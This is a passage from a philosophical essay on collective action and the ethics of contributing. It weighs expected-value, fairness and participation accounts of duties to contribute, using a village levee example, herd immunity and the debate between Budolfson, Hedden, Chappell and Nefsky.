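A more careful sceptic can accept that small chances count but deny that they are as large as Kagan supposed. Kagan's shopper put her chance of triggering an order at 1 in 25 because she had no idea how close the butcher was to ordering his next crate. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism and the problem with the expected consequences*, argues that people usually know more than she did.

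He imagines Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement and sells them online. Richard prints 20,000 shirts at the start of every month. For many years he has sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month, and a neighbour buys the rest cheaply to burn in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next.

So there is a sharp threshold at 18,000 sales, and crossing it would add 5,000 shirts. For one purchase to add one shirt on average, it would need a 1 in 5,000 chance of crossing the threshold. A customer who knows Richard's sales record knows that the chance is far smaller. Budolfson grants that the chance isn't quite zero, but he calls the expected effect of a purchase essentially zero.

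Even if the customer heeds Barnett's warning about overconfident forecasters, the purchase has very little expected effect. Suppose the customer allows a 1-in-100 chance that past sales are no guide this month, in which case any total up to 20,000 would be equally likely. The chance that exactly 18,000 other shirts sell is then about 1 in 2 million. Multiplying this by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of one four-hundredth of a shirt.

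Budolfson objects to any argument that, like Kagan's, equates the expected effect of one act with the average effect of all such acts. That step is justified only if you know nothing else about the case. In practice, the chance of being pivotal depends less on how many people are involved than on how far the expected total is from the nearest threshold. Richard's spare shirts act as a buffer by keeping the expected total away from the threshold, so that small changes in what individuals do don't change the outcome.

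Budolfson thinks real supply chains are full of buffers. Some meat at supermarkets and wholesalers always goes out of date and ends up as dog food or animal feed. Some American ranchers graze their cattle on government land and raise as many as their permits allow, and the number of permits doesn't depend on the price of beef. These buffers may be much smaller than Richard's, but Budolfson thinks their reliability matters more than their size, just as a small but certain lead in the polls can make a decisive vote almost impossible.

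He thinks that cooperation is often required in such cases, and that expected value therefore can't explain the duty. The sceptic's conclusion would also require that nothing else could explain it. He sets aside cases that involve rights, such as a group assault, where someone who joins in wrongs the victim even if the others would have done just as much damage.

Budolfson notes an awkward consequence of judging purchases only by their effects. Factory farmers could make their products permissible to buy by deliberately raising extra animals and wasting them, so that no customer's purchase ever made a difference, even though this would cause more suffering.

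### Whether buffers remove the small chance

Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but do not remove them. A wholesaler who can sell leftovers for dog food won't change his order because of one unsold chicken, but he will eventually change it if the leftovers keep growing. With such a buffer, a shopper is less likely to trigger a change, but any change she triggers is probably larger. Kagan had already accepted that thresholds might be widely spaced.

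Budolfson says that switching off the lights at home has practically no expected effect on how much power a region generates, partly because the change in one meter reading gets lost in the insignificant digits when the company adds up the readings. But suppose the company rounds its total to the nearest thousand units and plans its output accordingly. If a household uses one unit less, the rounded total usually stays the same, but about once in a thousand times it falls by a thousand, so the average reduction in output is one unit. *Five Fallacies of Collective Harm* describes the general mistake as claiming that a system isn't sensitive to small changes when it is sensitive to large ones and enough small changes make a large one.

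The two cases differ in what people know. Nobody knows the last three digits of a region's power consumption, whereas Richard's customer knows that sales are thousands short of the threshold. Hedden argues that shoppers are in the first position. They may know that unsold chicken goes to rendering plants, but they can't work out from this where the resulting thresholds are or how close current sales are to one. He admits that he doesn't know even roughly how many chickens people eat each year, and he doubts that industry experts could locate the thresholds.

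Budolfson also argues that the rare effects may be too small to make up for their rarity. Even if one purchase raised the price of cattle by a cent, ranchers would breed about as many as before, because their land, feed and budget matter more to them. Hedden answers that this is true at most in the short term. Lower profits this year leave ranchers with less capital next year, and may persuade a few to keep sheep for wool instead, or discourage newcomers from starting.

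Neither has figures to settle how large these delayed effects are. But Hedden doesn't need them to compensate fully. If a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of eating a hundred chickens, it is wrong to buy one even if a buffer cuts the purchase's expected effect on production by 99 per cent, to a hundredth of a chicken. Budolfson's argument therefore succeeds only where the expected effect is tiny compared with what the contributor gives up, which is a stricter condition than falling well short of the average effect.

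### What Hedden concedes

Hedden accepts, though, that no argument can show in advance, whatever the evidence, that contributing has the higher expected value. He also accepts Budolfson's verdict on the T-shirt case as described. And he grants that voters can learn from polls roughly how far they are from the threshold, so someone in a lopsided election may have no duty to vote.

He adds that more information usually weakens the case for contributing. A fully informed person would know whether their act was pivotal, and in most cases it wouldn't be. The case would grow stronger only for the rare person who turned out to be exactly at a threshold. This is an odd result for a duty based on expected value, because a shopper could usually expect to escape the duty by learning how the poultry trade works.

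Hedden finds some of these exemptions quite natural. He thinks he isn't obliged to farm, even though the world would go hungry if nobody produced food, because he knows that the world is nowhere near the point where one more farmer is needed. He even grants that the chance of making a difference can be exactly zero in an imaginary case with infinitely many people. Each person has a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many people flip theirs, but to heaven if only finitely many do. No single switch can turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has a reason based on expected value to leave theirs alone.

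Hedden's most important concession for public goods, made in a footnote, is that someone who knows neither the threshold nor the likely total might still know that the two will be far apart, because somebody arranged it that way. Hedden sees little sign of this in the chicken trade, where many independent producers come and go. But the organisers of a public good often arrange it. A sensible levee committee would choose a plan that needs fewer contributions than it expects to get, and any household that knew this could infer that its own contribution was probably surplus.

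### When the whole group would fail

Chappell has a reply to Budolfson that doesn't depend on how much people know about markets. He argues that a moral theory isn't flawed just because it excuses people from contributing when their contributions would change nothing. If everyone else is certain to do the harmful thing, a lone cooperator achieves nothing, so it is sensible to excuse her. In his view, the theory would have a real problem only if people all followed it correctly and together produced a result that was bad by the theory's own standards.

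So he compares the number of extra cooperators needed to get past the buffer with the number of people who would cooperate if morality required it. Suppose a thousand fans of Richard's T-shirts want him to print more, and each would buy an extra shirt if that were the right thing to do. With ordinary sales at 15,000, they can raise the total only to 16,000. Neither the individual fans nor the group has a reason to buy extra shirts, so the individual and collective verdicts agree.

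Now suppose there are 5,000 such fans. Together they could take sales to 20,000 and get another 5,000 shirts printed, one for each extra purchase. But past sales are now a poor guide, because all 5,000 are deciding whether to buy this month. If a fan thinks every possible number of buyers among the other 4,999 is equally likely, she has a 1-in-5,000 chance of being pivotal, so her purchase adds one shirt on average. Her expected effect again equals the average effect. Chappell argues that once there are enough willing people to cross the buffer, nobody is entitled to be so confident that it won't be crossed.

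This reply is strong where people are deciding afresh, but weaker where they have a long record of contributing willingly. Suppose a district of 1,000 households needs 600 contributions a year to maintain its levee, and between 850 and 900 households have paid each year for twenty years. As in the village, a contribution costs 1 and the levee is worth 5 to each household, or 5,000 in total, so the impartial test requires a household to pay if its chance of being pivotal is above 1 in 5,000. If a household allows a 1-in-100 chance that the record is no guide, and that any number of the others is equally likely to pay, its chance of being pivotal is about 1 in 100,000 and its contribution is worth 0.05 on average. It would have a duty to pay only if it put the chance that the record is no guide above 1 in 5.

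A more specific worry could give the household reason to contribute. If it had heard that this year's total might fall to between 550 and 650, even a chance of about 1 in 50 would be enough. Without such news, the sceptic is right about the consequences of one household's contribution, even though more than enough people are willing to pay.

Chappell could say that the verdicts still agree in a sense. The district would be better off if about 250 of the regular contributors stopped paying, so it's no surprise that any one of them is permitted to stop. But they all have this permission, and the district can lose only about 250 of them. If they all reason this way in the same year, the levee won't be repaired. They could foresee this, and a household that expected many others to use the excuse could no longer rely on the record, so the excuse is sound only while few people use it.

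This also doesn't solve the coordination problem that arises when every household expects the others not to pay. Several philosophers have tried to deal with such cases by having consequentialism also condemn people for being uncooperative, meaning unwilling to do their part in the best joint plan. *Evaluating the Uncooperativeness Solution to the Mismatch Problem* argues that this isn't a general solution, because individual and collective verdicts can differ even when nobody in the group is uncooperative.

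The replies to Budolfson therefore work better for chickens than for levees. Hedden's reply depends on people not knowing where the thresholds are, but a committee usually announces how many contributions it needs and may publish how many it has. Where it publishes both, a seventh household can know that its payment would be surplus, and neither Hedden nor Chappell gives it a reason to pay. Parfit suggests that even a reluctance to free ride may not move such a household, since people may feel it only when they think they are profiting at someone else's expense, which the seventh household is not doing.

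## The view that free riding is unfair even when it harms no one

A household that keeps its money after six others have paid for the village levee takes nothing away from them, but they may still have a complaint. Each of them gave up something for the levee, and this household benefits from it without giving up anything. Some philosophers think this is unfair to the six, and wrong for that reason, even if a seventh payment would have achieved nothing.

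### Hart's principle and Rawls's restriction

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the best-known principle behind this view in 1955. He held that when people run a joint enterprise under rules that limit their freedom, those who have kept to the rules have "a right to a similar submission" from those who have benefited (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on free riding).

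Suppose the village has a rule that every household pays 1 towards the levee, and six pay but four don't. On Hart's principle, the four owe their payments to the six, who can presumably insist on them or waive them. Staying dry because others followed the rule is enough to create this duty, even though the four never agreed to the rule.

Like Hart, John Rawls at first used this idea to explain why citizens must obey the state. By the time of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he had given up that explanation and narrowed the principle. In his later version, a person must do the part an institution's rules assign her if the institution is just and she has either voluntarily accepted its benefits or used the opportunities it offers to further her own interests.

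The requirement of voluntary acceptance matters a great deal for public goods, because many of them reach people who never asked for them. Someone who tunes in to a free radio station has accepted a benefit, but a household that already lived by a river gets a new levee's protection whether it wants it or not. On Rawls's version, that household owes nothing for that protection alone. A household that moved in because the levee had made the land safe, or that turned its newly dry cellar into a shop, has taken advantage of the levee and owes its share. Leist (2014), in *Why Participate in Pro-Environmental Action?*, proposes a similar basis for duties about pollution: people who regularly benefit from a collective practice must in fairness help to bear its burdens.

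### Benefits that nobody asked for

Robert Nozick's objections to Hart in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) show why a condition like Rawls's is tempting. In one of his examples, some enthusiasts set up a public-address system to entertain the neighbourhood and then demand that everyone else take a turn as disc jockey. In another, a gang throws books into people's houses and demands payment. Although the neighbours may well have enjoyed the music, and the enthusiasts went to some trouble, Nozick thinks the neighbours may fairly refuse. He thinks it is unfair to force a benefit on people and then demand something in return.

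Rawls's version avoids these examples, but it also excuses most of the households behind the levee. Richard Arneson (1982) and Garrett Cullity (1995) defended more of Hart's principle by explaining what is special about Nozick's cases. The encyclopedia entry illustrates their reply with a village under threat from tigers, where the villagers propose that everyone help to collect wood for a protective fence. Someone who refuses does seem to treat the rest unfairly, even though she will be safe behind the fence whether she likes it or not. The fence meets several conditions:

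- Its benefit clearly outweighs its cost for each contributor.
- The villagers share the benefits and costs fairly.
- Nobody can supply the protection to one villager without making it available to all.
- Nobody can supply it in a form that villagers are free to decline.

Nozick's examples fail the last two conditions. A bookseller can hand books only to those who pay, and music lovers can form a club, so it is reasonable to insist that they get people's agreement first. Villagers who waited for everyone to agree to a fence might never get the fence. Nozick's critics argue that if the villagers discussed the matter in good faith, and none claimed special privileges, they would have to accept a rule that everyone contributes. It would be unreasonable for a villager to propose going without a fence that requires so little from each of them, or to propose that only the others build it. George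 Klosko and others have extended this reasoning to important goods that a state provides, such as public order and security.

The levee meets these conditions for a household that gains 5 and pays 1. Suppose one household lives on a mound, so the levee is worth only 0.5 to it. Paying 1 would leave it worse off than having no levee, so under these conditions it owes nothing. An impartial calculation of expected value could still require it to pay, because its payment might protect nine other houses. If each of the other households has an even chance of paying, this household's payment is worth about 11 to the village on average. The two views therefore differ over who has the duty, because expected value includes the benefits to everyone, while this form of the fairness view obliges only those who gain more than they pay.

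A. John Simmons has raised this kind of problem for Klosko's project. It isn't obvious that every citizen gains on balance from the state, and citizens disagree about which goods it should produce. A villager who would rather be left alone can also ask why she must accept terms that are reasonable for members of a group she never wanted to join. This second objection seems stronger against making her pay than against criticising her. As the encyclopedia entry points out, her unfairness would not by itself justify force, and perhaps the others should just build their fence and think badly of her.

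### A privilege that depends on others

Suppose nine households are each 99 per cent certain to pay for the levee. The tenth then has about a 1.2-in-a-million chance of being pivotal. Its payment would be worth about 0.00006 to the village on average and would cost 1, so on the expected-value view it should keep its money.

Yet the household can comfortably exempt itself only because the others don't. If five households did the same, there would be no levee. The encyclopedia entry phrases the complaint against a free rider as a question about why she has helped herself to "a privilege that you rely on others' not taking". This complaint is different from saying that she has made anyone worse off. If it is sound, some acts are wrong even though they do no harm and carry almost no risk of it.

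Unlike expected value, the complaint also explains the difference between a household that has paid for repairs nine years running and one that has never paid. The first has carried its share and might reasonably ask for a year off, whereas the second has left the cost to its neighbours every time.

Jonathan Glover rejected this kind of appeal to fairness in a 1975 paper, which Nefsky discusses in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*. Eight people need to get a car up a hill, and six could manage it. If two stand and watch, the other six have to push harder, which is unfair. But Glover observes that "no-one has to vote harder because I do not vote", and he thinks it is mean-spirited to object when one person gains and nobody else loses. The levee is like voting, because a seventh payment doesn't reduce what the other six have paid.

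Nefsky replies that Glover has only contradicted the fairness view, whose defenders never claimed that the free rider makes things worse for others. She objects instead with a case in which one of the people beside the car, Small, is only as strong as a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and nobody else's work gets easier. Nefsky asks how a useless effort could be his fair share of getting the car up the hill. If there is some other useful job, he may have a duty of fairness to do that instead. Nor does it help to say that he should push so that everyone is equally tired, because by that reasoning a household could settle its debt for the levee by throwing its 1 into the river.

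This is a good objection to a duty to make a seventh payment when the levee fund already has enough, but it is weaker while the village is still collecting. Small's push would be useless however many others pushed, but any household's payment can be one of the six needed to build the levee. A household that leaves those payments to others avoids a cost it could have helped to cover.

### Vaccination against measles

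Much of the debate about fairness and thresholds concerns herd immunity, the protection that widespread vaccination gives to people who are not immune themselves. Bullen, Heriot and Jamrozik (2023), in *Herd immunity, vaccination and moral obligation*, give the standard formula for the share of people who must be immune:

1 − 1/R0,

where R0 is the average number of people that one case would infect if nobody were immune. If a fraction v of the population is immune and people mix at random, one case infects R0 × (1 − v) others on average. The outbreak shrinks when this number is below 1, which happens when v is above 1 − 1/R0.

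R0 for measles is usually given as 12 to 18, so the threshold is about 92 to 94 per cent. Since no vaccine works for everyone, the share of people who need the vaccine is higher. If it worked for 97 per cent of people, a population with no other immunity would need to vaccinate roughly 95 to 97 per cent.

In a town of 10,000 people, a disease with an R0 of 15 has a threshold of 93.3 per cent. With 9,333 people immune, each case infects 1.0005 others on average, and with 9,334 it infects 0.999. The person who takes the town across the threshold therefore reduces the average by 0.0015. Bullen and colleagues point out more generally that just above or just below the threshold, each case still leads to about one more, and any difference in the number of infections takes a long time to show. The last few refusals matter just as little when the town is well past the threshold. If 95 per cent are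 immune, one fewer immune person raises the average from 0.75 to 0.7515.

Giubilini, Douglas and Savulescu (2018), in *The moral obligation to be vaccinated*, argue that people ought to be vaccinated however little each vaccination adds to a community's coverage. They begin with the duty of easy rescue, which requires someone to help when she can do others great good with little sacrifice, as when a passer-by can pull a drowning child from a shallow pond. They then apply this duty to groups. A town can protect its most vulnerable members if each healthy person accepts an injection and a very small risk of side effects, so the town as a whole ought to do so. Fairness requires its members to share that burden, so each person who can safely be vaccinated ought to be.

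Giubilini and colleagues' argument also implies that people can have a duty to contribute when refusing would not be free riding. Suppose a community has herd immunity against measles but not against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Someone who refuses both vaccines is free riding only on the protection against measles, but the argument implies that she has a duty to get both. Giubilini and colleagues also describe polio outbreaks in which health officials ask people who have already had the injected vaccine to take an oral one too, because its weakened virus spreads and helps to protect others. These people need no further protection, so they would not be free riding if they refused. Giubilini and colleagues think these people still have a duty to take the oral vaccine, though perhaps a weaker one.

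Bradley and Navin (2021), in *Vaccine Refusal Is Not Free Riding*, reject the comparison with free riding. White (2021), in *Can One Both Contribute to and Benefit from Herd Immunity?*, reports one of their arguments as being that nobody can do both, because a person who is immune no longer needs other people's immunity. White replies that vaccinated people do benefit. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, they too needed hospitals with room for other patients and an end to general restrictions. Vaccines also fail or wear off. Giubilini and colleagues cite figures for the whooping cough vaccine of 70 per cent effectiveness in the first year and 30 to 40 per cent after four years, so many vaccinated people still depend on other people's immunity. The objection also doesn't affect the argument from easy rescue, which doesn't depend on the contributor benefiting.

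Ivanković and Savić (2021) make a more basic criticism in *Three Harm-Based Arguments for a Moral Obligation to Vaccinate*. They accept that fairness considerations are sound but think that harm comes first. A duty to help create herd immunity weakens when coverage is well above or well below the threshold. But people still have a growing reason not to expose others to infection themselves when coverage is below the threshold, and a reason to keep a margin when it is above, because vaccination rates can fall and populations are not uniform.

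Giubilini and colleagues also rely on the risk of infection. They suppose, for illustration, that one unvaccinated person in a thousand infects somebody else. Vaccination is therefore a poor test of whether fairness alone can create a duty, because someone who refuses it nearly always adds some risk. A household that doesn't pay for a finished levee adds none, so anyone who thinks the household acts wrongly must have a reason other than risk, most obviously fairness.

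### When nobody contributes

If all ten households keep their money and the river floods the village, nobody has claimed a privilege that the others gave up, and nobody seems entitled to complain. The duty to contribute that seemed firm when nine households were paying no longer applies, even though the village now needs the money. The encyclopedia entry concludes that people's reluctance to cooperate could, at least in theory, bring catastrophe on everyone without anyone having done wrong.

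Cullity accepts much of this. In a 2000 paper that Nefsky quotes, he argues that people who share a collective obligation must do their share once others have begun to meet it. Before anyone has begun, the group is acting wrongly, but no individual takes advantage of the others by refusing to start. Nefsky concludes that appealing to fairness cannot fully answer someone who says that contributing is pointless, because it gives no one a reason to contribute first.

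If three households pay and the levee fails, Hart's principle implies that the other seven owe them nothing, because they got no benefit. On Cullity's later account, the seven may have acted unfairly, since the village ought to have built a levee and they left the attempt to the three. Cullity's verdict seems better if the seven could see that others were trying. His account also makes the duty depend on what the group ought to do, rather than on what each member gains.

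Giubilini and colleagues think that if a community ought to create herd immunity, each member owes a share even before there is anything to free ride on. White mentions such a duty in a footnote and treats it as separate from the duty not to free ride. Mark Navin, whom Giubilini and colleagues quote, denies that fairness requires anything unless most other people are acting on the same duty. Giubilini and colleagues reply that concern for others' welfare takes over when few people have had the vaccine, because an unvaccinated person is then more likely to infect someone. They add that a person may owe her fair share of tax even if most people around her evade theirs. They admit that a duty of this second kind would be weak, that it would get weaker as more people refused, and that few readers may share the intuition.

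The answer about welfare doesn't apply to the levee, because a household that pays alone protects no one, not even itself, whereas a vaccination can protect somebody even if nobody else is vaccinated. That leaves the comparison with tax, which implies that the household should give up its money for nothing. The household might still have a duty to offer to pay if others will, but that differs from a duty to pay.

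People who come later may have a complaint even when contemporaries have none against each other. In the popular story about Easter Island, which may not be true, the islanders used up their natural resources and destroyed their civilisation. The encyclopedia entry argues that islanders who all consumed without restraint would have had no complaint against each other, but that the last generation would have had one against its predecessors, who took more than their fair share of resources that could have kept supplying everyone. The entry extends this argument to climate change, where later generations bear much of the harm from earlier emissions.

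This fills only part of the gap. If the villagers had dug away a natural riverbank to sell the gravel, their children could likewise complain that their parents had taken something that partly belonged to the children. But if the villagers never built a levee, they took nothing from their children's share. The children would have to say that their parents had a duty to provide one, and fairness gave no basis for that duty.

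### When another payment would be wasted

Six households that have paid for the levee may still have a claim on the other four, which the four can meet by compensating them. The levee cost 6, so an equal share for each of the ten households is 0.6. If each of the four pays 0.6, the six receive a total of 2.4, or 0.4 each.

| Arrangement | Payoff to each household that pays for the levee | Payoff to each of the others | Village total |
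|---|---|---|---|
| Six pay and four keep their money | 4 | 5 | 44 |
| All ten pay | 4 | – | 40 |
| Six pay and the other four compensate them | 4.4 | 4.4 | 44 |

Compensation treats everyone equally without wasting anything. It also avoids Nefsky's objection, because the money goes to the people with the complaint instead of into the river. If fairness required all ten households to pay into the levee fund, each would be 0.4 worse off than under compensation.

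How much the tenth household owes is harder to settle if the other nine have paid, since the levee needed only six payments. An equal share is 0.9 of a payment if it's based on what the nine spent, and 0.6 if it's based on what the levee needed. If the nine paid because they couldn't be sure enough others would, the three extra payments were a sensible precaution, and the tenth should probably share their cost. If they ignored an announcement that the fund was full, it's less clear why the tenth should pay for their mistake.

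The village could also decide in advance who will pay. It might draw lots to choose the six, which gives each household a 4-in-10 chance of being excused and an average cost of 0.6. If the collection recurs every year, each household could pay in three years out of five. Rawls holds that a person's duty is to do her part as the rules define it, and under these rules a household does its part by taking its chance or its turn. An excused household has no privilege that it denied to the others. The neighbours object to a household that keeps its money and afterwards points out that the village could have spared four payments, because that household has excused itself.

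If a lottery picks exactly six households, a single default leaves the levee short. If each household has a 5 per cent chance of failing to pay, all six will pay only about 74 per cent of the time. If the village picks eight, at least six will pay more than 99 per cent of the time. The village can then fairly ask for more contributions than the levee needs, as long as the two households left out didn't excuse themselves.

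A lottery for exemptions from measles vaccination would have few places to offer, because a threshold of 92 to 94 per cent leaves room for only 6 to 8 per cent of people to lack immunity. Babies, people whose medical conditions rule out the vaccine, and people for whom it doesn't work take up much of that room, and they have a better claim to it than healthy adults who would rather not have an injection. One person also can't give part of a vaccination to another as compensation. For people whose beliefs or fears make vaccination a heavy burden, Giubilini and colleagues suggest an equivalent contribution to public health, and compare this to the exemption of pacifists from military duties.

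## The view that contributing matters as a share in what a group does

If all ten households pay for the levee, each can truthfully say that the village would have had one without its money. Most would also say that they helped to build it, and they may think that this was reason enough to pay. Philosophers have tried to explain this thought in several ways. A payment might help to produce the levee without affecting whether it gets built, it might be one of the levee's causes, or it might make the household a member of the group that built it. Other philosophers start from the claim that the village as a whole ought to have a levee, and ask what its members owe as a result.

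### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, traces the worry that contributing is pointless to the assumption that an act can help to bring about a result only if it can make a difference to it. She rejects this assumption. Writing before that year's American election, she suggested that many people who would vote for Hillary Clinton saw their vote as a small step towards getting her elected, though they didn't think the result would depend on it. She thinks they were getting something right. But she doesn't count every causal contribution as help, because some are superfluous.

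Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, sets out Nefsky's test for telling them apart. An act of a certain kind can help to bring about a result if, when the person acts, both of these are possible:

- The result fails to come about, at least partly because too few people act in that way.
- The result comes about, at least partly because enough people do.

Asker illustrates a superfluous contribution with a leaking ship. The passengers are bailing with buckets, and if they don't bail fast enough, infallible pumps will start just in time. If the passengers do bail fast enough, each bucketful may be part of what keeps the ship afloat, but it doesn't help in Nefsky's sense, because the ship was never going to sink.

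For the levee, the answer depends on how many other households pay and on whether they have already made up their minds for good.

| Others who pay | If the household decides while the others could still go either way | If the others' choices are already final |
|---|---|---|
| Four | It has a reason to pay, but its payment doesn't help, because there is no levee | It has no such reason, because the levee can't succeed |
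| Five | It has a reason to pay, and its payment helps and is pivotal | The same |
| Nine | It has a reason to pay, and its payment helps without being pivotal | It has no such reason, because the fund is already full |

Nefsky agrees with Parfit that a household has no reason of this kind to add to a fund it knows is full. She disagrees with the expected-value view about why people have a reason to pay before then. A household that meets her test will usually have some chance of being pivotal, but she doesn't think its reason comes from that chance. This difference matters most where there may be no such chance. In her example, a larger version of Parfit's water cart, ten thousand people each have a pint to give to ten thousand thirsty men. One pint gives each man a single extra drop, which seems too little for him to feel, yet all the pints together would relieve the men's suffering.

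The two views can also differ about the levee in a case where Nefsky's test looks less attractive. Suppose the other nine households all belong to one chapel and will do whatever their minister advises, so that either all nine pay or none does. Nobody yet knows what he will advise. The levee might fail for lack of payments and might succeed because there are enough, so the tenth household passes the test. But its money is certain to be either wasted or surplus, and it is hard to see how paying would help anyone. Nefsky could add a condition to exclude this case, but it would have to cover how the household's payment might combine with the others, which brings back much of the idea of being pivotal.

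### How weighty the reason is

According to Asker, Nefsky holds that the strength of a reason to help depends on how much the result matters, how large a causal contribution the act could make, and how uncertain the result still is. Nefsky is more tentative about the third factor, which makes the reason strongest when the chances are close to 50–50.

Suppose again that each of the nine other households pays independently with probability p. At p = 0.5, the levee has a 50 per cent chance of success if the tenth household pays, so the reason to help is at its strongest. At p = 0.9, that chance rises to 99.9 per cent, and the reason should be weak. But the household's payment would then almost certainly be part of what builds the levee, and Asker remarks that this might, if anything, make the reason stronger. Both answers are awkward. If the reason grows with the chance of helping, it is strongest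 when success is nearly certain and disappears once success is certain. If the reason weakens as success becomes more certain, a household with reliable neighbours has little reason to pay, much as on the expected-value view.

Asker's main criticism applies Nefsky's own standards to Nefsky's view. Nefsky rejects expected value as a general solution partly because, in some important cases, it gives people no reason to contribute, or one that a minor pleasure or convenience could outweigh. Asker argues that reasons to help have the same weakness in large and complicated cases. For example, people who want to close factory farms can stop buying chicken, but a new law could close the farms whatever shoppers did. Even if many people stopped buying, producers might find new markets or cheaper methods. A shopper's reason to refrain then rests on a small chance of making a small contribution.

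One answer is that reasons to help are strong by default, because an act that helps makes real progress towards the result, whether or not enough people join in. Asker replies that a defender of expected value could equally claim that any chance of making a difference, however small, creates a strong reason. Another answer draws on Nefsky's view that people have a subjective reason to act as long as, for all they know, their act could help. Asker objects that people need some evidence that their act might be useful, since otherwise they could acquire strong reasons simply by staying ignorant.

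Asker grants that the account does better in simple cases, where individual contributions largely determine the result. The levee case is one, unless the regional government is likely to build a levee anyway. The account may also supply reasons in cases without thresholds, where expected value might supply none. Fanciullo makes a more sweeping objection in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, arguing that Nefsky's account has problematic results in a certain range of cases, so we may never have a reason to help. Fanciullo adds that if we do have a reason to act in such cases, it can't be the one Nefsky identifies.

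Asker raises a further difficulty about what counts as an act of the relevant kind. If the kind is "adding water to the cart", adding a single drop qualifies just as adding a pint does, although ten thousand single drops would do the men no good. In a note to a later paper, Nefsky says that a view can allow that there is a reason to add a single molecule, provided that the reason to add a pint is much stronger. Asker thinks that this kind of answer resolves much of the difficulty, but that it still doesn't pick out a reason specifically for acts that could together relieve the thirst. The problem hardly arises for the levee, where the size of a contribution is fixed in advance.

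None of this yet makes the payment a duty. Nefsky thinks morality should provide obligations in these cases as well as reasons, and she proposes the imperfect obligation that lets Ms. Green take her occasional drive. She agrees with Sinnott-Armstrong that a particular Sunday drive isn't wrong, and thinks it is usually a mistake to try to show that any one act is obligatory. This view suits driving much better than it suits a levee that the village pays for only once. A household that gives generously to other causes could say that it contributes often enough, and it isn't clear that Nefsky could insist on this payment.

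### Being one of the causes

The political theorist Richard Tuck, in *Free Riding* (2008), distinguishes threshold cases such as voting from both the prisoner's dilemma and free riding. He argues that a vote can cause the result without being necessary for it, because it can belong to a set of votes that was enough to produce the result.

Suppose a candidate wins by 60 votes to 40. None of her supporters is pivotal, because 51 votes were enough for a majority. If officials count the ballots in a random order, each of her 60 votes has a 51-in-60 chance of being among the 51 that gave her the majority. Likewise, if all ten households pay for the levee in a random order, each has a 6-in-10 chance of being among the six whose money completed the fund. Someone who wants to be among those who bring about the result therefore has a good chance of succeeding, even with no chance of being pivotal.

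The order of counting seems a strange basis for credit, and a broader test of causation doesn't depend on it. In an example from the legal scholar Richard Wright, seven defendants each release one unit of pollution, and five units are enough to cause an injury. According to notes on adambrown.info, no defendant's unit was necessary for the injury, but each was a necessary part of a sufficient set made up of that unit and four others. By this test, if seven households pay for the levee, all seven are among its causes.

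This may well be the right way to assign liability for pollution after the event. It helps a household less in deciding whether to pay, because being a cause isn't obviously worth 1. If nine neighbours are certain to pay, the tenth household can join the set that builds the levee only by taking a neighbour's place. Parfit's fifth rescuer could likewise cause a hundred miners to survive by stepping onto the platform, but he ought to go elsewhere. A defender of Tuck might say that someone with two keys to a locked door has a reason to use one of them, even though the other would also open it. That is true, but she has no reason to push in front of a friend who is already opening the door.

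Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, sketches a test that also applies to sets of acts, but before people have acted. He designed it for harms that increase gradually, but we can extend it to the levee. If all ten households are inclined to pay, five would have to change their minds for the levee to fail, and each household belongs to many possible groups of five. A household's payment counts if there is some chance that the other four members of such a group all pay and some chance that none of them does. Once the neighbours' choices are final, no such group can make a difference, so the payment does not count.

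In another of Parfit's examples, a thousand torturers each press a button that increases the current through a victim by an amount too small to feel. Spiekermann accepts the implication that if 999 have already pressed their buttons, the last is permitted to press hers. In practice his test is close to Nefsky's, and it also gives the tenth household a reason to pay while the chapel still has no minister.

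### Taking part

Some philosophers think that taking part in what a group does matters in itself, whatever the individual act achieves. Nefsky (2023) argues in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* that such views can't work unless they rest on some account of how the act could influence the result.

She first considers Christopher Kutz's view that a person takes part in a joint project by acting with the intention of doing her part. Someone who believes her pint of water is useless to the thirsty men will wonder why adding it would be doing her part. Kutz might answer that adding the pint expresses solidarity, but she could express solidarity just as well by holding up a banner and keeping the water.

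Jan Willem Wieland and Rutger van Oeveren proposed a simpler view to avoid these problems. Contributions add directly to something measurable, such as the water in the cart or the money in the levee fund, and enough of it produces the benefit. On their view, anyone who adds to it is part of the group that produces the benefit, whatever her intentions, and so has a moral reason to add to it. Unlike Nefsky's account, this view gives a household a reason to pay even when the fund is already full.

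Nefsky tests this view with a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. Three walkers want to feed two starving hikers. One has a $5 note, another has a $10 note, and the third has only a quarter. The two notes together buy three bars, and the quarter can't buy another whatever the others do. On this view, the third walker would still be taking part by adding to the money in the machine, and so would have a moral reason to put the quarter in. Nefsky finds this implausible, and compares it to asking a fourth person to hold the bars for a moment so that he can take part as well.

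Her example of a harmful group counts even more strongly against the view. Two villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who can't swim, and you get in to rescue him. Your body raises the water by an amount too small to matter. On Wieland and van Oeveren's view, you have thereby joined the villains, which gives you a reason to stay out of the water, though the rescue outweighs it.

A defender could reply that the quarter was never going to buy anything, whereas payments like a household's 1 do fund levees. The distinction is fair while the village is still collecting. But it appeals to what the payment might achieve, which is the instrumental basis that Nefsky says participation needs. Once the fund is full, another 1 is as useless as the quarter.

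Nefsky adds that even if taking part gives people a reason to contribute, it doesn't determine how much they should give. A household that dropped a penny into the levee fund would take part as fully as one that paid its 1. She compares this to attending a concert, where someone who takes up two seats doesn't take part any more than his neighbours do.

The view also gives people the same reason to contribute whether or not the result is still in doubt. Nefsky imagines that a perfectly reliable machine will fill the water cart after everyone has had the chance to add a pint. She thinks people should have more reason to contribute without the machine, but Wieland and van Oeveren's view treats the two situations alike. Wieland later let the strength of the reason vary with how likely the group is to succeed, which makes it strongest when success is certain. Villagers would then have the most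 reason to pay for a levee when their money was no longer needed.

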